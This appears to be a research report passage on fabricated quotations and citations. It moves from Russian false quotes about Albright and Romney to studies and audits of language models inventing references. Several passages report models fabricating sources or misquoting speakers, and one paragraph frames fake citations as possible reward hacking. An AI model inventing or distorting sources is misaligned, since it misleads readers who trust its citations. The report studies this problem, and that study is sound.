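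Another supposed source appeared later, in December 2006, when Boris Ratnikov, a retired general of the Federal Guard Service, which protects Russia's leaders, told a government newspaper that the service had read Albright's mind in 1999. He claimed it had found that she hated Slavs and was indignant at Russia's natural wealth. Ratnikov later told The Moscow Times, for *Putting Words in Albright's Mouth*, that he hadn't taken part in the mind-reading. He had only analysed data from colleagues, who worked by "tuning in" on a picture of her.

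This story is so odd that even people trying to correct the record have got it wrong. Stout (2015), in *(W)Archives*, a column on the history of national security, rightly dismisses the remark but traces it to Ratnikov's 2006 claim. The remark was already circulating in 2005, so it cannot have first appeared in Ratnikov's interview.

In 2007, a mechanic from Novosibirsk asked Vladimir Putin about the quotation during the president's annual call-in programme. Putin replied that he didn't know of the statement and called the idea "political erotica", but added that some politicians did think that way. His answer endorsed the suspicion behind the quotation without vouching for the quotation itself. When The Moscow Times asked the mechanic for his source, he had none and admitted that he might have made a mistake.

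Some listeners took Putin's answer as evidence that the quotation was real. Robert Shlegel, an activist in a pro-Kremlin youth group, told the newspaper that "the president's words could hardly have been unfounded." Shlegel believed that Albright had made the remark in an interview on Pushkov's programme, but the programme's chief editor said she had never been interviewed there. Albright said through a spokeswoman, "I did not make that statement, nor did I ever think it." Putin's spokesman wasn't sure whether the quotation was genuine, but said that Russia obviously had ill-wishers.

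Albright's denial was much plainer than anything China had said about the South China Sea, but it made little difference. At a press conference in December 2014, Putin said that Russia had heard "even from high-level officials" that its possession of all of Siberia was unfair. He no longer named Albright and gave no date or place, so nobody had anything specific to check or deny.

Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, used the remark as evidence of American aims. RFE/RL's *Top Putin Ally Says U.S. Wishes Russia Did Not Exist* reports a June 2015 interview in which he said that the United States "would very much like Russia not to exist at all". He also repeated Albright's supposed words as fact that year, according to VOA. In January 2016, he repeated the idea without mentioning Albright, saying that Washington might be seeking Russia's collapse to gain resources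 that it thinks Russia "does not deserve to possess" (The Moscow Times, 2016).

This comes close to a false quotation entering a threat assessment, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether the remark shaped Patrushev's opinion or he only used it to support an opinion he already held. In *Russian General Uses Fake Romney Quote About Alleged Plans to 'Destroy Russia'* (Galperovich, 2016), two Russian military analysts explained such quotations differently. Alexander Golts thought that Russian leaders used them as propaganda and didn't care whether they were true, in which case the quotations would do little to change the leaders' own beliefs. Pavel Felgenhauer believed that the general staff fed the leaders false information to persuade them of threats that didn't exist, which would mean that false evidence does affect their beliefs. Neither analyst produced documents to support his account.

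The history of the quotation that prompted the article is much clearer. In September 2016 General Sergei Kuralenko, the head of the general staff's academy, told a Defence Ministry forum that Mitt Romney had promised to destroy Russia, and showed the full text on a screen behind him. It came from Fognews, a satirical website that openly described its stories as ridicule and had published it in 2012, during Romney's campaign for the US presidency. The missing qualifier in this case was that the quotation was satire. Romney had called Russia America's "No. 1 geopolitical foe" in a real interview that year, which probably made the fake sound more plausible.

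### Charles Armstrong's history of North Korea

A respected academic book can also contain misleading footnotes. In 2013 Charles Armstrong, a historian at Columbia University, published *Tyranny of the Weak*, a history of North Korea's foreign relations that won a prize from the American Historical Association. In 2016 Balazs Szalontai, a historian who had worked extensively in Hungarian archives, accused Armstrong of taking material from his own earlier book on North Korea. Armstrong acknowledged citation errors and returned the prize in 2017. Columbia announced in 2019 that it had found plagiarism in the book.

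Szalontai's accusations went further than the finding of plagiarism. He alleged that Armstrong had attributed the borrowed material to documents in other archives, and that some of these documents did not exist while others were unrelated to the subject. A finding of plagiarism does not by itself establish that anyone invented a source, so the claim that Armstrong invented archival sources remains Szalontai's allegation.

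If he is right, the events in the disputed passages may still have happened, since Szalontai had found them in real documents. But a historian comparing the two books would seem to find the same episode in the archives of two countries, when only one set of documents had recorded it.

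## How language models produce false references and quotations

A language model can take just a second or two to write a reference to a document that doesn't exist, and no one has to intend to deceive. Forging an archival document takes a person more care. If an analyst asks a chatbot for sources on whether Norvia wants to be the first country to reach AGI, the answer might include a nonexistent article by Dreve in the *Norvian Quarterly of Strategy*, with a volume number and page range.

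### Why a model can write a reference to nothing

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can fill the fixed format of a reference with names, title words and journals that often occur together in a field. Dreve's name often appears near "AI", and volume 12 of a journal is as plausible as volume 9, so a reference can look right without matching any published article.

A language model is more likely to get a reference's details right if they appeared often in its training text. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computing topics and looked up all 100 references. Nineteen were entirely made up. Among the other 81, references to more frequently cited papers matched the real details more closely (a correlation of 0.75), and above roughly 1,000 citations the model reproduced them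 almost word for word. The test was small and covered one model in one field, and citation counts are only a stand-in for how often a reference appeared in the training text.

Niimi also shows how a fabricated citation can combine real parts. When asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The journal it named is real, two of the surnames it listed belong to people who had published together, and "RFM and CLV" begins the title of a real paper.

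*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models gave titles and first authors more accurately as a paper's citation count rose, but accuracy on the year showed almost no such relationship. It also found that models merge the records of similar papers. Few scholarly works get close to 1,000 citations, and an article by a Norvian deputy minister might have only two.

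Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain mathematically why errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. ("Hallucination" is the field's term for a plausible falsehood produced by a model.) They compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half errors drawn at random, and sort it by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The two error rates are then related by

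err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_sort is the share of the pile that is sorted wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible-looking true and false statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which is normally small after the first stage of training. The ratio |V|/|E| is also small when there are many ways to be wrong. A person's birthday has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, and the titles Dreve could plausibly have written far outnumber his real articles. If the training text offers no clue, sorting is no better than chance, so err_sort is about one half and nearly all the model's statements on the subject are false.

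Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a newly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others the text missed. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles that were plausible but wrong.

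The proof applies to the model after its initial training on text, and it doesn't show that false answers are inevitable. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to encourage such replies because most tests of AI give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would score 2p − 1 on average, and guessing would be better only when p was above one half.

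*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the idea of reward hacking to references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure at the expense of the goal behind it. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and this rewards answers that look supported, so a convincing but false footnote would fit the definition. This is still a hypothesis. If it's right, larger models and better search tools may not be enough to stop fabrication.

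Asking for references also affects whether a model produces them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions with and without a request for references. Without the request, none of 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, though the software that searched them was deliberately strict and would have missed a vague phrase such as "a Norvian study from 2021". Chatbots with web search also add links without being asked. An analyst who writes a paragraph first and then asks a model for footnotes risks getting fabricated ones, because the model may produce a reference for every gap, whether or not a suitable source exists.

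### The forms that fabrications take

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* divides its 100 false citations, all from papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, into five forms.

| Form | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", placed in a real engineering journal |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added, and the wrong conference and year |
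| Working identifier that belongs to another work | 4 | A paper on "few-shot learning" whose number leads to an unrelated paper |
| Unfilled template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Invented title that suits the field | 1 | A nonexistent article on the inner workings of GPT-2, under the name of a likely author |

Each citation also received a second label for its next most prominent feature. For 29 citations, this label marked an identifier that leads to an unrelated work. Together with the four in the table, about a third of the citations had this flaw. It can easily occur by chance. The archive arXiv, for example, numbers papers by year, month and order of arrival, so a made-up number will often match a real paper.

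The study also reports that all 100 citations combined several kinds of deception, but this means little because the coding procedure gave every citation a second label. The categories also overlap. A "total fabrication" is supposed to have a false identifier, but some citations with that label have a real identifier that belongs to another paper. One person did all the coding, and the sample contains only citations that the detection company GPTZero had flagged.

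One of the 66 invented references, to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in a draft of another paper, whose authors later removed it. The study suggests that a model learned the reference from that draft and reproduced it. The NeurIPS authors could equally have copied it themselves, as scientists copied misprinted page numbers long before chatbots.

Naser's audit seems to contradict the finding that most false citations are entirely invented. Of the citations that failed its checks, 58.3% closely resembled a real paper and another 31% looked like damaged versions of one. Only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references rather than invent new ones.

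Much of the difference comes from the samples. GPTZero looked for citations that nobody could find, while Naser counted every citation that fell short of a fairly strict match. Weaker resemblances also prove little, because titles in the same field share many words and an invented title will resemble some real one by accident. Both forms of fabrication occur, but neither study can establish how common each is in ordinary use.

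### Error rates by model

Naser traces this line of research to Walters and Wilder (2023), who asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They checked 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Newer tests cover many more models and find a much wider range of fabrication rates.

The largest comparison by number of models is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, from September 2026. The researchers took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full with an identifier. They repeated two versions of the prompt and obtained 24,518 usable responses. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web. The researchers then looked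 up every title in four indexes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Real title, with an identifier that leads to the paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | Real title, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | Title not found in any of the indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to give a reference | 1.7% |

Errors in authors, journal or year did not count as fabrication, so the researchers measured them separately. Among the verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically, the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. This fits the evidence on memory, since first authors' names appear in print far more often than their co-authors'. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field.

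Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. But Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the prompts, and the 10.2% rate includes those refusals in the total. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% and rarely declined. Both ways of counting are useful to an analyst, because a refusal is a nuisance but puts no false source into the report. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of responses with every detail right, at 54.6%.

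Models released in 2026 did better than average, but they still gave fabricated references in 35.3% of responses. The task may have been harder than an ordinary request, because 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference and some of their claims may have no real source. The models seldom reproduced these published fabrications and usually generated different ones, which suggests that most of the fabrications were not copied from their training text.

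Naser's audit, from March 2026, covers structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, three times each, and produced 69,557 citations. The share that failed verification ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates exclude refusals because they are calculated per citation rather than per request. The two GPT-5 models gave roughly half as many citations as most of the others, which may have lowered their failure rates.

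This audit could count a real work as fabricated if the citation got its details wrong. Each citation received up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and needed 80 to pass. A real title could therefore pass with the wrong year, but not if the authors were wrong too. When Naser also accepted scores of 65 to 79, the fabrication rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 56.8% to 22.8%. By the audit's counts, the rate across all ten models fell from about 42% to 17%. The lower figure is probably closer to the share of references to works that do not exist, because an AI model with web search checked 75 of the citations that scored 65 to 79 and judged 71 to be real.

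All ten models did worse when asked for recent works. The reported failure rates for the two kinds of prompt are 74.1% and 55.0%, but both are higher than the audit's overall average, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Worse results for recent works make sense, since a new title has had less time to appear in other texts.

Xu and colleagues had 13 models generate 375,440 references in 40 areas of computer science and found fabrication rates from 14.23% to 94.93%. They compared titles only, so a real title with the wrong authors counted as valid. *New sources of inaccuracy?* mentions a test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with broad consensus. Fabrication rates therefore depend heavily on the model, the topic and the method of counting. Newer versions do not always fabricate less. The rate Naser measured fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o-mini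 and GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two generations of Claude Haiku.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

With retrieval, the model can copy the title and date of Dreve's speech from a real record instead of guessing them. A link taken directly from the search results will also lead to a real page.

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still corrupt bibliographic details while processing the results. The search may also find nothing suitable or the wrong document. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cites error rates of 17–33% for commercial legal research tools that consult a database of case law before they answer. Those figures, from a study by Magesh and colleagues, include answers that misstated the law or cited real cases that did not support them, so they do not measure how often the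 tools invented cases.

The main remaining problem is that models cite real pages for claims the pages do not support. In one answer about American tariffs, Google's Gemini wrote that they applied to "fentanyl-related items" and cited a White House page. According to the page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. A working link makes this kind of quotation error look more trustworthy than an ordinary mistake.

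Models can also present paraphrases as direct quotations. Suppose a news article says that Dreve "warned that whoever reaches AGI first would set the rules". A model asked for his exact words might put the reporter's summary in quotation marks and attribute it to him. The quotation would be invented, even if it was close to something he said.

Translation can also produce false quotations. Dreve spoke in Norvian, and the model may translate his sentence and put the English in quotation marks without saying that it is a translation. One run might give "will write the rules" and another "could shape the rules". An analyst who can't read Norvian can't tell which is closer, and the choice affects whether Dreve seems to be making a prediction or a threat. Human translators make such choices too, but they usually sign their work and can explain it. None of the tests described here measures how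 often models present a translation as the speaker's own words.

Web search may also make models less likely to decline a question. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live search.

### Quotations from chatbots with web access

The best evidence on quotations comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked whether each direct quotation matched the cited source and was attributed to the right speaker.

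The EBU and BBC judged that 12% of the 1,053 answers containing direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20%, and Copilot the lowest, at 4%. These are percentages of answers, some of which contained several quotations, so the rate per quotation may be lower. They can't be compared directly with the 8% of medical quotations that have major errors, because the medical studies measure whether a source supports a claim rather than whether the words are exact.

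Several of the false quotations concerned politics:

- Asked whether the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini quoted a description of him as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU". The source it cited did not contain the phrase.
- ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the evaluator thought the error probably came from them.
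- Perplexity quoted a statement about Turkey as saying that the criteria for EU membership "remain unmet". The source attributed the statement to the European Parliament, which had said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation".
- ChatGPT credited the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with words spoken by his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The cited source named the right speaker.

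The change in the Turkish example would matter to an analyst of intentions because the real sentence states a bargaining position, while the altered one only describes Turkey's progress. The Zelensky error gives a minister's opinion a president's authority, even though every quoted word is accurate. Gemini also presented satire from Radio France as fact and altered its wording, a mistake much like General Kuralenko's with the fake Romney quotation.

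The study tested free products from mid-2025, so its percentages may not apply to current products. It also used a fixed set of news questions, most of them about widely covered events. Dreve's speech might have one transcript and two short news reports, which would give a search tool much less text to retrieve.

### Research agents

A deep research agent is a system that runs many searches on its own and writes a long report with citations, which makes it useful to think tanks that need reports quickly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* compared two such agents with eight models that use ordinary web search, on 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. Overall, 10.7% of the web addresses the agents cited appeared to be invented, compared with 4.8% for the search models.

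The average for the agents mostly reflects one product. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, and 13.3% of its links were invented. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than for most of the search models. The test counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy, so a real page that had disappeared from an obscure ministry website could be counted as invented.

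The researchers did not measure invented quotations and wrote that these need a separate study. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, as it examines how information changes inside three open-source research systems. In a typical system, one component searches and summarises the results, another writes notes from the summaries, and a third, the "orchestrator", assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues liken this to a game of telephone. To find the stage where each error began, they sampled sentences from each component and checked them only against the material that component had received.

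Researchers checked AI systems' output for unsupported statements and for missing or incomplete citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the passages copied directly from a source had problems, usually because the excerpt had lost necessary context. The error rate was 62.0% when the system summarised several documents together, and 70.8% in the notes it wrote from search results. In another system, MS-Agent, summaries of single documents had an error rate of 0.9%.

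In AI-Q's finished reports, 84.7% of the errors arose at the final stage. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were problems with citations. A sentence with a missing footnote may be true, so these figures don't measure how many statements were false. The sample was only 20 research tasks, and another AI model did the grading. Its grades matched those of human reviewers on 76% of 50 test sentences.

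An agent summarizing the story of Dreve's dinner remark could leave out the unnamed guest, as the think-tank author did, and the orchestrator would then have no sign that the source was weak. Hirsch and colleagues improved the citations by giving the orchestrator original excerpts instead of notes and by telling it to avoid uncited information. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%, so most of the problem remained.

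### Foreign-language and policy sources

No public test appears to have measured how often models invent or misquote statements by foreign officials when asked about a rival's policy. The usual methods would count a real Norvian strategy paper as fabricated if it wasn't in a scholarly index. To test models fairly on policy questions, researchers would need original-language transcripts and people who can read them.

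*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) comes closest to testing official sources in another language. It poses 120 questions in both Arabic and English about Saudi Arabia's data protection law and its European counterpart, the GDPR. The prompt lets the model say that it is unsure or that no such article exists, instead of guessing. Some questions are traps for which this is the right answer. The model GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly in 60% of 153 responses and gave a fabricated answer in 24%. The "fabricated" category includes answers that cite a real but wrong article of the law.

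A law is much easier to check than a minister's career of speeches and interviews, because it has numbered articles and an official text. The Saudi results therefore don't establish how often models produce false political quotations, but they do show that a model can give false answers even when it is offered the option to say it is unsure.

Language models seem to produce more false references on less familiar topics, which gives some reason to expect many false references to policy sources. Naser found a failure rate of 26.6% for AI research, which is plentiful online, and 50.1% for structural engineering, where much of the literature is behind paywalls. Naser also cites a mental health study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28–29% on less visible disorders. In another study, the rate exceeded 80% for prompts that mentioned lower-income countries. If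 the same pattern holds for politics, models are more likely to fabricate references about a little-known official in a small country than about the president of a large one.

Famous statements may be an exception, because thousands of pages repeat them and a model can reproduce them closely. But a model can reproduce a false quotation just as closely if enough pages repeat it. It could give Albright's supposed remark about Siberia in much the same words every time, because so many people have written that she said it.

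## How many fabricated references reach published research

Authors, reviewers and editors can remove a chatbot's false references before publication, so its error rate does not measure how many reach print. Several teams have therefore searched published papers for references to works that do not exist. The two largest audits each covered about 2.5 million papers. One found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers, while the other estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone.

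### Telling a fabrication from a failed search

A search that fails does not prove that a work is invented. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 citations in 50 surveys of AI research and classed 17.0% as "phantoms" that matched no record. But 78.5% of the phantoms were probably real papers whose details the software had garbled while extracting text from PDF files. Only 48 citations, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. İlter later retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

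Databases are also incomplete, so a search can fail to find a real work. The two large audits handle this problem differently.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their study as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers open-access papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. The team kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number each article has in the PubMed index. That left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

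Their software looked up each identifier and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. When the two disagreed, filters set aside harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. The software then searched four databases for the cited title. If any database listed it, the team counted a reference error, because the work was real and only the identifier was wrong. If none did, they counted a fabrication.

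With so many references, the filters have to be strict. Wrongly flagging just 0.01% of them would produce 9,710 false cases, more than twice the number the team reported. The team put the system's precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flags is not fabricated, but they did not estimate how many fabrications it misses. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

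The 4,046 fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. In 2025 it was one in 458. The "12-fold" rise in news reports refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 to more than 50.

### Subtracting the errors that came before AI

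*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references from four collections. Three hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN (the Social Science Research Network) for social science, law and the humanities. The fourth is a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

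This team searched for references by title instead of by identifier. Their first search, of two databases, matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries unlikely to be academic works, repaired badly extracted titles, and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

Some references still had no match, including references in papers older than ChatGPT. Those older failures came from formatting problems and from works that the databases don't cover, and they were about equally common every year until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat them as background. In simplified form, their estimate is

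hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before late 2022.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2021 and 14 had none in 2025 (these figures are invented). The audit would attribute four of the 14 to language models, but it couldn't identify which four.

The subtraction works only if ordinary failures stayed as common as before. If authors had simply begun citing more obscure works, the audit would count those as hallucinations. But the unmatched share rose in all four collections, which differ in subject and in how they record references, so a software change at one archive can't explain the increase. The Google Scholar step probably causes some undercounting, because it accepts a reference if several papers cite the same title, even if the work was invented.

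By August 2025 the estimated share of hallucinated references was 1.91% on SSRN, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. The data end that month, and the total of 146,932 assumes that the trends continued until December.

### Why the totals are so far apart

The second audit covers more fields, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central alone for August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz's team found in the archive's open-access papers over three years.

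The identifier rule probably matters most. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the *Lancet* audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's identifier. Any invented reference without an identifier was among the 23% that the team excluded. In the sample of false NeurIPS citations described earlier, only about a third had an identifier belonging to another work.

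The figure of 4,046 is therefore close to a minimum, while 146,932 is a statistical estimate that could be too high or too low. Running both methods on the same references would show how much of the gap comes from the identifier rule, but no published study seems to have done this.

### Smaller audits

Three teams used software to flag suspect references in computer science conference papers, then checked each flagged reference by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered three conferences on language processing, and Xu and colleagues covered eight on AI and computer security. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences.

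*Nature*'s news team took a broader sample. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) report that the company Grounded AI ranked more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand.

| Audit | Papers examined | Share with a false reference, earlier | Share with a false reference, latest |
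|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million, biomedicine | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842, language processing | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381, AI and security | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Bienz and colleagues | 353 from 2025, supercomputing | none found (2021) | 3.7% (2025) |
| Naddaf and Quill | over 4,000, all subjects | not measured | at least 1.6% (2025) |

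The studies define false citations differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. Sakai and colleagues counted a citation as false if two or more details, such as the authors and the venue, matched no reliable source. Some of those would count as bibliographic errors in this report. Xu and colleagues separated untraceable citations, which made up 603 of their 738 invalid ones, from those with wrong details.

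In *Nature*'s sample, 65 of the 100 publications cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 were sound, and the journalists couldn't decide about 13. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. Naddaf and Quill call this a rough estimate. It may well be low, because nobody checked by hand a few hundred more publications that the software had marked as risky, and because large publishers have more resources for catching bad references than small ones.

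Fabricated references were still appearing in research papers in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) notes that the organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

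### Is AI the cause?

The timing of the increase, after 2023, is good evidence that language models caused much of it. In both large audits, the steepest growth began in mid-2024. Topaz's team points out that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with chatbots would have started to reach the archive in large numbers at about that time.

Publication delay can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues saw the same timing in preprints, which are posted without waiting for a journal. They suggest that the growth followed the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that collect citations for the user. Xu and colleagues found no clear rise until 2025 at the conferences they studied, and they suspect the cause is AI agents that draft whole sections of a paper.

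Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the writing in arXiv abstracts was AI-assisted. Subfields and individual papers with more AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated references (the correlation across subfields was 0.44). But paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications, may have become more active over the same period. CIDRAP reports that Topaz's team found signs of paper mills, including 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects. The two explanations overlap because paper mills can also use language models.

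None of this proves where any single false reference came from. The untraceable references Xu and colleagues found in papers that predate ChatGPT must have had other causes, and an author today can copy a false reference from a database without using a chatbot. Disclosure rules haven't helped much. All four supercomputing conferences required authors to acknowledge their use of AI, but none of the papers Bienz and colleagues examined acknowledged using it for citations.

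Occasionally an author admits how the false references arose. In July 2026 *PNAS*, a leading science journal, retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), report that the authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers to format as references and hadn't checked the result.

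### One or two among many

Most affected papers contain very few false references. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had one or two, and the other 246 had three or more. Xu and colleagues found a single invalid citation in 88.7% of their affected papers. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match. Papers in which at least half the references had no match became only slightly more common.

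A few papers contain many more fabricated references than the rest. In a 2025 article on a surgical technique for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team could check were fabricated. All 18 fitted the article's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors.

Spot checks are unlikely to find a single false reference. If a paper has 40 references and one is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it. Topaz told 林 (2026) in an interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot he was using to polish a commentary had added a false reference, and that he missed it even though he had checked the citations. The journal's editor caught it.

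Review articles, which summarise other research, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the *Lancet* audit, compared with 10.6 for other types of paper. Reviews also have longer reference lists and the rate is per paper, so this 57% difference does not show that review authors are more careless. Topaz says authors are especially likely to use AI to gather and organise literature. Errors in reviews can do more damage because doctors who write treatment guidelines rely on reviews.

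A journal's prestige is a poor predictor of its rate of hallucinated references, except at the extremes. When Zhao and colleagues divided biomedical journals into ten groups by impact, the lowest-impact group had the highest rate and the highest-impact group had the lowest, but the eight groups in between showed no clear pattern.

### What SSRN shows about social science

Zhao and colleagues found much higher rates in social science and computer science than in other fields. Their social science figure comes from SSRN, where about one reference in 52 was hallucinated by August 2025, seven times the rate in PubMed Central. SSRN is the closest of the four collections to research on rival states' intentions, since scholars of politics and law post working papers there.

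SSRN also differs from the other collections in more than subject. Unlike papers in PubMed Central, its papers have not been peer reviewed. Last authors on the affected papers had published 73.2% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable SSRN papers, and many were newcomers. The share of papers with mostly unmatched references also rose more on SSRN than elsewhere, by two percentage points. The average may therefore overstate the risk in a paper by an established specialist, and it doesn't cover think-tank reports that never appear on SSRN.

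One journal editor's experience suggests that the problem reaches political science. Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She caught these before publication, but most other journals may check less carefully.

Even on SSRN, fabricated references are probably much less common than references that misrepresent real works. Before AI, the pooled rate of major quotation errors in medicine was 8%, about four times SSRN's rate of hallucinated references, although the first is a share of quotations and the second a share of references. Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethics specialist at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that wholly invented citations are the "tip of the iceberg" and that inaccurate or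 biased AI-generated citations are a bigger problem.

### How much editors and moderators catch

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. These had a hallucination rate of 2.2%, far above that of accepted papers, although moderators don't systematically check references. But arXiv accepts many more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations were in papers it accepted.

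They also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. But Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Naddaf and Quill that his company's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submitted manuscripts as in published ones, which suggests that publishers catch a large share.

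Both findings could be true. The bioRxiv comparison includes only preprints that a journal accepted, so it leaves out manuscripts that editors rejected over their references. Journals may reject many of the worst manuscripts and still seldom correct a single false reference in a paper they accept. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

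### After publication

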